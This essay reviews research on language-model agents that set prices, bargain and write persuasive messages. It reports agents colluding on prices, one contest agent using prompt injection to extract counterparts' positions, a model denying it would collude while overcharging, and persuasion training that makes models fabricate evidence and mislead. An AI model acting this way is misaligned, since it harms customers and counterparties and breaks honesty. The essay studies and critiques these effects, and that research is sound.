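*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports a pricing game with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

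An explicit agreement like this is an easy case for competition law. It also fits poorly with the idea that a strategic, rational actor would betray its partners. Promises change nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated game, talking can help sellers settle on one of many possible equilibria, and these agents immediately used it to do so.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because competition also produces identical prices, just above cost, when sellers have equal costs and customers buy whatever is cheapest. Anthropic doesn't report the game's price levels or how many times it ran the game, so the result shows that these agents can form a cartel quickly but is little evidence of how often they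 would, or what customers would pay.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which can eliminate competition. If so, markets with more varied sellers should be more likely to stay competitive.

### When the sellers differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, to test how several kinds of difference between sellers affect collusion. They began with differences in patience, where the theory is clearest. Collusion requires both sellers to be patient, because an impatient seller will undercut a patient one, which then has no reason to keep charging a high price alone.

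A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when the rival has undercut it, so its threat to retaliate is not very credible. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and their information by restricting the rival prices they could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
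| Two impatient | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between the models reduced the overcharge by more than half, but a difference in size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so they ended up with almost the same overcharge as two equal models, although they took longer to reach it.

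The result for impatience seems to conflict with another trial by Fish and colleagues. They told GPT-4 that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and its average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Its notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Perhaps an instruction to give future profit less weight still prompts the model to take it into account. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a specific period over which to maximise profit, which may be easier to act on than a general preference.

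### Which models, and what they can see

The sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* differed more obviously, because their models came from different companies. Four sellers at a time used the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or set to its minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds.

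Four Claude sellers earned 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four sellers using OpenAI's GPT earned less than they would have under competition because they priced too high. Their prices averaged 2.62, more than a monopolist would have charged, and many customers bought nothing.

Gemini sometimes made a similar mistake. It always opened at a price of 3.00, and in four of its 20 runs all four sellers kept that price and earned less than half the competitive profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A competent strategic optimiser would have cut its price, so these results fit Amadae's picture of a strategic rational actor poorly. A regulator who looked only at profits would also miss the harm to customers.

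Mixing the models didn't reliably help customers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers in the same market earned 92% of the extra profit, more than either model earned when competing only with copies of itself. When the four sellers each used a different model, they earned only 2%, compared with an average of 40% when all four used the same model. But the study tested seven mixtures, which raises the odds that one would look unusual by chance, and none of the differences is statistically significant after a standard correction for this.

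Profits followed a clearer pattern. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices up, and its rivals profited by charging a few cents less. When Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different versions of the instructions, the seller with the more aggressive version likewise charged less and earned more.

A firm that copied the most profitable seller in such a market would choose a system that undercuts its rivals. If every firm did so, no seller would keep prices high, and the profits from undercutting would shrink. The way firms choose their systems might then make the market more competitive, which would benefit customers. Nobody seems to have tested this by letting firms switch between language models over time.

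The same kind of model can behave very differently depending on what the firm shows it and asks it to choose. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In one, the model saw its rival's price in every past round and chose a new price each round. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds it chose a range of prices with a probability for each. Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first set-up and 95% when both used the second.

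The researchers then changed one feature at a time, in a market where customers are slower to switch sellers. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the overcharge. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each variation was run only five times and the results varied a lot. Still, the results agree with Keppo and colleagues that what a seller can see of its rivals is important.

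Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy, though. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't. The second seller learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and raised its prices too. Prices were lower than when both sellers could see everything, but still well above the competitive level.

The second set-up also produced the most aggressive competitor in any of these studies, a language model that took about 71% of the industry's profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning programs. It did this mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. A firm could therefore have good reason to buy a language model even if the model never raised prices. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned.

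Having more sellers may not protect buyers much either. The overcharge in Keppo and colleagues' markets almost vanished once there were five sellers, but four Claude sellers colluded very successfully in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

### Warnings, fines and new competitors

A model's assurance that it will not collude is weak evidence that it won't. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT, it replied that it would not collude and that fixing prices is illegal and unethical, but the same model had overcharged customers in their experiments. A firm's lawyers may not be able to rely on such an assurance either. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

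In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit ban on collusion in a game where two firms choose how much of several products to make, and the market then sets the prices. The firms can collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faces little competition for the ones it makes. The researchers compared markets with no rules, markets where the instructions prohibited collusion, and markets with a public rulebook and automatic penalties.

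In the third kind of market, software checked the public results for signs of collusion and applied the penalties in the rulebook, but could not directly change the agents' decisions. There were 90 runs under each set of rules, covering pairs of the same model and pairs of models from different companies. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with penalties. Average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. The ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion.

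The effect is large, and it fits the idea that changing the rules of a game can matter more than telling the players to behave. But the penalties and the measure of success both depended on how the firms divided the market, so agents could have learned to avoid the patterns that led to penalties without becoming more competitive in other ways.

Garra found similar results in trials with DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, even with the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices the most, to below the competitive benchmark for that market.

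The damages in this trial were certain to affect profits, whereas a real cartel may never be caught. In the example of the two shops, each seller makes an extra 6 a week by colluding. If a court orders a seller that is caught to pay three times its extra profit, or 18, collusion becomes unprofitable only when the chance of being caught for each week's overcharging is above one in three. Authorities would need to detect tacit collusion between programs that often, and such collusion may not be illegal. In practice, somebody would also have to run the random seller and bear its losses.

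Warnings against collusion may still be worth including because they take almost no effort to add. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. But relying on such a warning would be unwise, because models have reacted so differently and an apparently harmless sentence about profitability can raise prices.

### From setting prices to running a shop

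Besides setting prices, running a business involves finding suppliers, negotiating with them, answering complaints and deciding what to stock. Each of these tasks creates opportunities to mislead people that a pricing game doesn't offer. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 Vending-Bench experiment in which models colluded by communicating in ways other than through their prices. They suggest that real markets might therefore show more collusion than their own experiment, in which models could communicate only through prices.

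However, an agent with more freedom can also find more ways to compete. It might win customers with better service or look for a cheaper supplier, neither of which is possible in a game with fixed products and costs. A pricing game is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI shopkeeper would make its whole business more or less competitive. It is also no guide to how honest the shopkeeper would be, because an agent in the game can lie only to other sellers.

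The pricing experiments leave out much of what restrains a real shop. The simulated customers can buy from a rival or buy nothing, but a formula calculates each round's sales from that round's prices alone, so overcharging in one round doesn't reduce sales in the next. A shop with a reputation to protect might charge less than these agents did, although loyal customers might also let it charge more. Except in the trials of countermeasures, nobody could investigate or fine the sellers.

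There is also no human manager. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares price changes and a human operator approves them. A manager could reject prices that would upset customers, or stop an agent from undercutting a rival that was certain to respond. But a manager who sees good profits may have no reason to interfere, particularly if nobody intended the high prices.

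There is still little evidence from actual businesses. Anthropic's Project Vend let Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, according to Keppo and colleagues. Fish and colleagues report that Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, also use such tools. These examples show that firms are willing to let language models influence prices, but not what happened to competition afterwards.

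Fish and colleagues also cite research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The finding covers AI pricing in general, and the faster growth could as easily come from firms judging customers better as from firms competing less. Separating the two explanations would take a study like the German petrol station one, with records of which local rivals had adopted language models and when. Keppo and colleagues consider language model deployments too recent to have produced public data on that scale.

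## Agents that bargain on behalf of people

Unlike the pricing agents, which competed with other sellers for the same customers, a bargaining agent negotiates with another party, and both sides lose if the deal falls through. Large firms already use such agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Walmart platform that negotiates more supplier contracts than its staff could handle one by one.

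If competition rewards ruthlessness, as Amadae and Harris fear, an agent that treats the other side well should do worse than one that doesn't, and its owner will have a reason to replace it. Bargaining is a good test of this because both sides can gain from a deal but still disagree over how to divide the gains.

### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose a landlord would let a flat for $900 a month or more, and a tenant would pay up to $1,100. They have $200 a month to share. At a rent of $1,000, each gains $100, and at $1,050, the landlord gains $150 and the tenant $50. Changing the rent only moves money from one to the other. Negotiation researchers call this claiming value.

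The landlord and tenant can also negotiate the length of the lease. A second year is worth $100 a month to the landlord, who won't have to look for a new tenant so soon, while being tied down is as bad for the tenant as paying another $30 a month. Agreeing to the second year therefore raises their combined gain from $200 to $270 a month. If the rent also falls from $1,000 to $935, each gains $135 instead of $100. Trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another creates value in this way, and negotiators call it logrolling.

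To find such a deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about, but either side can use what it learns against the other. A landlord who knows that the tenant would pay $1,100 can hold out for that amount. So there is a reasonable case for revealing little.

However, holding out can also lose the deal. A tough landlord who insists on $190 of the $270 and closes half of all deals averages $95, while one who settles for $120 and closes nine in ten averages $108. If the tough landlord closed six in ten, he would average $114 and do better than the one who settles. Unlike the low price in the example of the two shops, toughness is not a dominant strategy. If the tenant also insists on $190, the landlord does better to accept $80 than to get nothing.

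### The MIT competition

Vaccaro's team, mostly at MIT, tested this in February 2025 by inviting people to write instructions for language model agents, which then bargained with each other. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents completed 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of several scenarios. One was a negotiation over the price of a chair, where any gain for one side was a loss for the other. The others were a rental contract and a job offer, where logrolling (trading concessions across issues) could create value.

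Another language model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being forceful and pressing one's own needs). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions as a check.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents did better on nearly every measure across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. These agents reached more deals, earned more for themselves and created more value with the other side. They also left a better impression, although the ratings came from other AI agents. Dominant agents got better prices for the chair.

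In the rental and job negotiations that reached a deal, warmer agents earned less than colder ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warmth no longer made a significant difference to joint gains once the negotiations without a deal were left out. So warm agents did better overall by closing more deals rather than by getting better terms.

The paper is less clear about how many deals dominance prevented. It describes dominant agents as more prone to deadlock, but also reports no significant effects of dominance beyond the value an agent claimed.

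The contest didn't assign warmth at random, so participants who asked for it may have written better instructions in other ways. The contest also counted the other side's impression towards the prizes, which gave participants a reason to write friendly agents, though this can't explain why those agents earned more for themselves. The agents on the other side were also language models, which might respond to courtesy more readily than a professional buyer would. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will put up with rudeness.

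The agents' encounters were one-off, which makes the result more impressive. A warm agent had no reputation to protect and no prospect of future business, and it still earned more. (Vaccaro and colleagues compare this with the success of "nice" strategies in older tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but there "nice" meant never being the first to defect. An agent can be charming and still drive a hard bargain.)

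In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 of the negotiations, the agent that claimed the most value was a ruthless one. It used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the other agents reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. It ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents on its counterparts' ratings of the impression it left.

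That rating lowered the agent's place in the contest, but it would not hurt a firm that never expected to meet the same supplier again. Deployers could therefore favour such an agent, at least until other agents learned to ignore the hidden commands. The agent's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

The best all-round agent in that version had instructions to work through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before negotiating, and to keep that analysis from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the impression it left. Careful preparation seems to have given it most of what the injection agent won, without the hostility.

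### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade the belongings of the company's employees, whereas the competition used imaginary goods and its participants could lose only a prize. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 people in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting the people they represented.

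Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person was equally likely to be represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and nobody knew which until the end. In that market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

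In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, and they got better prices on average. In one extreme case, the same seller offered the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, and Haiku sold it for $38 while Opus sold it for $65. The table compares the effect of having the stronger model with the effect of telling an agent to bargain aggressively.

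| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points (not significant) | +5.2 percentage points (not significant) |
| Price received by a seller | +$2.68 | about +$1 (not significant) |
| Price paid by a buyer | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

Half of the items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. Aggressive sellers at first appeared to earn about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for this, the difference fell to about $1. Agents ignoring their instructions doesn't seem to explain the small effect. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every negotiation that Anthropic quotes.

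The test of aggression was somewhat weaker than the test of the model, though. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person with and without Opus, but people chose their own bargaining style, and Claude decided from the interviews which of them counted as aggressive. A small benefit from aggression could easily have gone undetected. In the first row, the two effects are similar in size and neither is statistically significant, which shows how uncertain these estimates are.

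The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Someone who sells a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

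The participants were colleagues trading things they could do without, which Anthropic says didn't make for an especially competitive market. Aggressive bargaining might matter more between firms with money at stake. Anthropic also cites a study by Imas, Lee and Misra which found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

### When agents can choose whom to deal with

A buyer with a bad offer can often go elsewhere, which should limit what a ruthless seller can get. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market to see how well agents use that freedom. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wanted a particular dish and outdoor seating, for example, their agent could search for restaurants,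 ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

The researchers measured the result for each customer as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any of them. The value was twice the average price of the order. If a dish cost $10 on average, a customer who bought it at that price gained $10, but one whose restaurant turned out to have no outdoor seating lost $10. The agents' instructions were to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

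When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, the best models came close to the highest possible total for customers. They did worse with an ordinary text search, though the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes.

When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have exaggerated its decline. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results.

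One problem was that every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. The customers' agents rewarded speed, although they were supposed to make businesses compete on quality and price. A restaurant that discovered this would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

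A race between businesses to make the first offer would make the market more competitive in one sense, but it would do customers little good. A strategic buyer would wait for a second offer, so the race wouldn't come from agents being too strategic. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may wait for more offers. If they do, businesses will have less reason to race and more reason to cut prices.

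### A better agent or a tougher one?

Aggressive bargaining got better results in some negotiations, but the evidence doesn't show that cooperative agents generally lose to ruthless ones. None of the experiments had people conduct the same negotiations without agents, so they can't show whether AI bargains harder than people do.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's capability matters more than how aggressively it bargains. The clearest comes from Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees across six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. However, both markets used only Claude, and Anthropic sells the stronger models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

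The MIT results show that instructions can matter a great deal when participants write them carefully. A few words about haggling in a ten-minute interview are a much weaker intervention than a strategy someone has spent days testing.

Weak agents can also cost their owners money even when the other side isn't ruthless. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that negotiated a discount on an iPhone's usual price of about $1,000 and bought it for $900, although its user had hoped to pay $500. In the same research, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. The disadvantage in Project Deal was about 12% of the average price, perhaps because second-hand goods have no standard price to limit haggling.

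Even a capable agent needs to know what its owner wants. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat their agents ordered 61% of the pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to this missing information rather than to how the agents traded. Telling such an agent to bargain harder would not help it pick the right book.

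Developers may also set limits on how an agent treats the other side. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's interests. Professional rules of this kind could forbid tactics such as prompt injection. They would do less to address unequal capability, because a more capable agent can get a better price even if it treats the other side politely.

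Unequal capability between agents could start an arms race. By Anthropic's estimates, a seller gains $2.68 per item by upgrading to Opus and a buyer saves $2.45, so if both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents. If the better model cost each of them an extra $1 per deal, each would still do better by upgrading, whatever the other did, but once both had upgraded, each would be roughly $1 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if both agents are courteous. The two would come out ahead only if the stronger model found deals that the weaker one missed. People with Opus did complete more deals, but some of those may have been deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

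## Language models trained to win customers, voters and followers

The people in Anthropic's markets and the MIT contest could tell their agents how to bargain but couldn't retrain them. A firm can also retrain its model, by rewarding it for whatever customers preferred. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty when it writes sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. The trained models won more often, and in most cases also misled people more often. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which, according to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, describes traps in which competition drives everyone into a race to the bottom.

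Some of the paper's best-known figures are weaker than they look, but later experiments give its main idea better support.

### Learning from an audience

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each task they took 1,024 real texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The texts were Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, biographies of candidates for Congress, and news articles. They instructed the models to write something persuasive about each text while staying faithful to it.

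In training, the model wrote two messages about the same text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 different people, who each commented on both messages and chose one. (The personas that El and Zou print as examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.)

The simpler of the two training methods keeps the message that most personas chose, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. If *a* is the source text and *m* the winning message with its reasoning, training minimises

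−log π(*m* | *a*),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to writing *m*. In other words, training makes the winning message more likely. The other method adds a term for the personas' comments *t*₁ to *t*₂₀:

−log π(*m* | *a*) − Σ log π(*tᵢ* | *a*, both messages).

The model then also learns to predict what people will think of a message, which might teach it which parts of a pitch work.

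Neither formula includes a measure of truth. The personas couldn't check whether a pitch was true either, because they saw only the two messages, not the product. Inventing a silicone case for a watch can only help a pitch with them, whereas a real customer might return the watch case.

### What counted as misleading

To measure the side effects, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each test message with its source and asked a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe. The misrepresentation probe draws on American consumer law and covers messages that recommend, justify or play down unfair or deceptive business practices. The populism probe covers charged phrases such as "take back". The harmful encouragement probe covers messages that promote or glamorise dangerous or illegal acts. The disinformation probe, used for both elections and social media, covers any number that the source doesn't contain.

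That last definition covers a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had at least 78, but it misses any false claim without a number and counts a true statistic from outside the article as disinformation. Populist language isn't necessarily dishonest, but El and Zou include it because they think it oversimplifies political questions and polarises voters.

El and Zou also labelled 20 messages per probe by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them on 18 of the 20 for every probe except harmful encouragement, where it agreed on 16. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but only ten of each 20 messages were harmless. That is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of a few per cent, which is as high as most of the rates they measured.

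| Share of messages flagged | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation: Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation: Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, populism: Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections, populism: Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections, disinformation: Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
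| Elections, disinformation: Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation: Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation: Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media, harmful encouragement: Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media, harmful encouragement: Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase. The abstract reports relative changes, which make changes in small rates look large. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, or about 32 more posts in every 1,024. Llama's rate fell by 28.9% under the same training but remained higher than Qwen's.

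### The headline figures

According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The version trained on winners alone had the 6.3% increase in sales, along with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained on winners and comments.

The abstract's election figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4% in vote share with that training. Llama's increases were 26.2% in disinformation and 8.5% in populism, so combining the models understates the first and overstates the second. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model. El and Zou's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference,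 combines the figures in the same way.

The 14.0% increase is also fragile, because it amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the probe three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other run, in which it flagged 1.76% before and 2.73% after.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained Llama, which had learned from neither audience, had a social media disinformation rate of 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. A change of two percentage points can therefore occur without training, and Llama's apparent improvement may be largely noise.

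With the second audience, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, by 18.0% and 19.3%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation reached 4.79% again when the model learned from winners and comments, but fell when it learned from winners alone. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the other changes depend on the audience. That seems fair for populism, but misrepresentation was so rare that I would want many more messages before relying on its measured rates.

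### What a win means

The "6.3% increase in sales" that El and Zou report is an excess win rate, not sales growth. It is the share of contests that the trained model wins against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. Trained Llama won 56.3% of its contests. Every persona had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't change, and the trained seller gained customers only by taking them from the other seller.

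If the other seller trains its model too, the advantage disappears. When the two trained versions of Llama competed for the same customers, they came within half a point of an even split. Sellers who train their models are therefore in the same kind of arms race as bargainers who upgrade from Haiku to Opus, but their customers may also get more misleading pitches.

To check whether the pitches worked on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. The choices were also hypothetical, since participants spent no money and received no products.

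Training made pitches more appealing in the human test, but false claims probably weren't the main reason. When Llama was trained on winners and comments, the share of its pitches flagged for misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, misrepresentation would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. By the same calculation, disinformation explains at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts. Unless the probes missed a great deal, most of the extra wins came from something else, such as better style or exaggeration too mild to flag. A seller might therefore be able to give up the false claims and keep most of its gains.

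### Was competition the cause?

El and Zou trained the model by comparing its drafts only with each other. No competitor changed its pitch in response, so the experiment shows the effect of training a model to win an audience's approval, whether or not anyone else is competing for it.

El and Zou also didn't train a model on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the change comes from the retraining itself. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but they declined about as much after training on the same amount of text from Reddit. El and Zou trained their models on the models' own writing, so the effect of retraining might be smaller, but they didn't measure it.

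The study also didn't test a model rewarded for truthfulness as well as for winning. The models were instructed to write faithful messages, but the training didn't enforce this. The study didn't compare them with human copywriters either, so its results can't show whether a trained model misleads customers more than a marketing department does.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed the rival altogether. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger Qwen model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was essentially

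*r* = μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt and μ₃ the probability after the third turn. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence much easier to identify than in a sales pitch.

Training made both prosecutor models more persuasive to a stubborn juror, whose belief started at 10%. The average increase in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prosecutor was instructed to be honest. The trained models also fabricated more when they tried to sell houses or give nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

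This is much stronger evidence than a few extra flagged pitches, and it shows that rivalry isn't necessary. Competition may still matter because it gives firms a reason to train their models this way. But the juror was unusually easy to fool, because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, which left it no reason to question an invented witness.

Some false statements by the models trained as prosecutors were mistakes that happened to earn a reward. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, models with more training accepted more of the same claims as true. In other cases, a model's written reasoning correctly listed the forbidden tactics before the model used them anyway.

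Other training experiments have had mixed results on how easily this happens. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reinforcement learning for bargaining profit increased deception without directly rewarding it. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of reinforcement learning towards a business goal raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which wasn't a statistically clear change. Fine-tuning the model for honesty made it lie less often. The amount of training and the way the reward works probably both matter, so other sales models may not show the sixfold increase that Wei and colleagues found.

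### Larger models

El and Zou also retrained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. The model gained up to 8.1 points in sales, but El and Zou report only its wins and not whether it became more misleading.

Researchers studying larger models have mostly changed the models' instructions instead of retraining them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 imaginary situations. Each bidder was given its own abilities and costs, while the client received only the bidders' claims. GPT-4o, which played both the client and the auditor, flagged at least one falsehood in between 84% and 94% of single bids when the instructions did not mention deception.

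The bidders could then review a contest and rewrite their own instructions. In the version that explicitly allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins, but in their other results, permission to deceive made bidders lie more without reliably helping them. In one pairing, the win rate was 80% without permission and 66% with it. Qwen may have learned several things from reviewing its defeats, so something other than better lying may explain its higher win rate.

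These bidders misled their clients before anyone trained them to win, and language models in simulated shops have done the same. Larger models may therefore already behave badly before commercial training, and it is still unclear how much worse that training would make them.

### What honesty costs

Wei and colleagues ran the comparison that El and Zou lacked. They kept the game but changed the objective, cutting the reward by 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic the prosecutor used. A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds would cancel the reward for even a perfect result.

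With the penalty, the number of forbidden tactics per trial fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. The models also gained much less persuasiveness, with the shift in the juror's belief growing by 27% and 26%, compared with roughly 76% and 132% without the penalty. This comparison is approximate because the penalised models trained for longer and had more detailed instructions. If only one firm adopted the penalty, it might therefore lose customers to a competitor, although Wei and colleagues didn't make the two kinds of model compete.

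When the models first learned from honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, forbidden tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and persuasion improved by 31% and 49%. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to persuade the juror, but the smaller models seem to have needed help finding them.

Remedies that required fewer resources were less effective. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. Teaching a model to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at doing so, but barely changed how often it used forbidden tactics.

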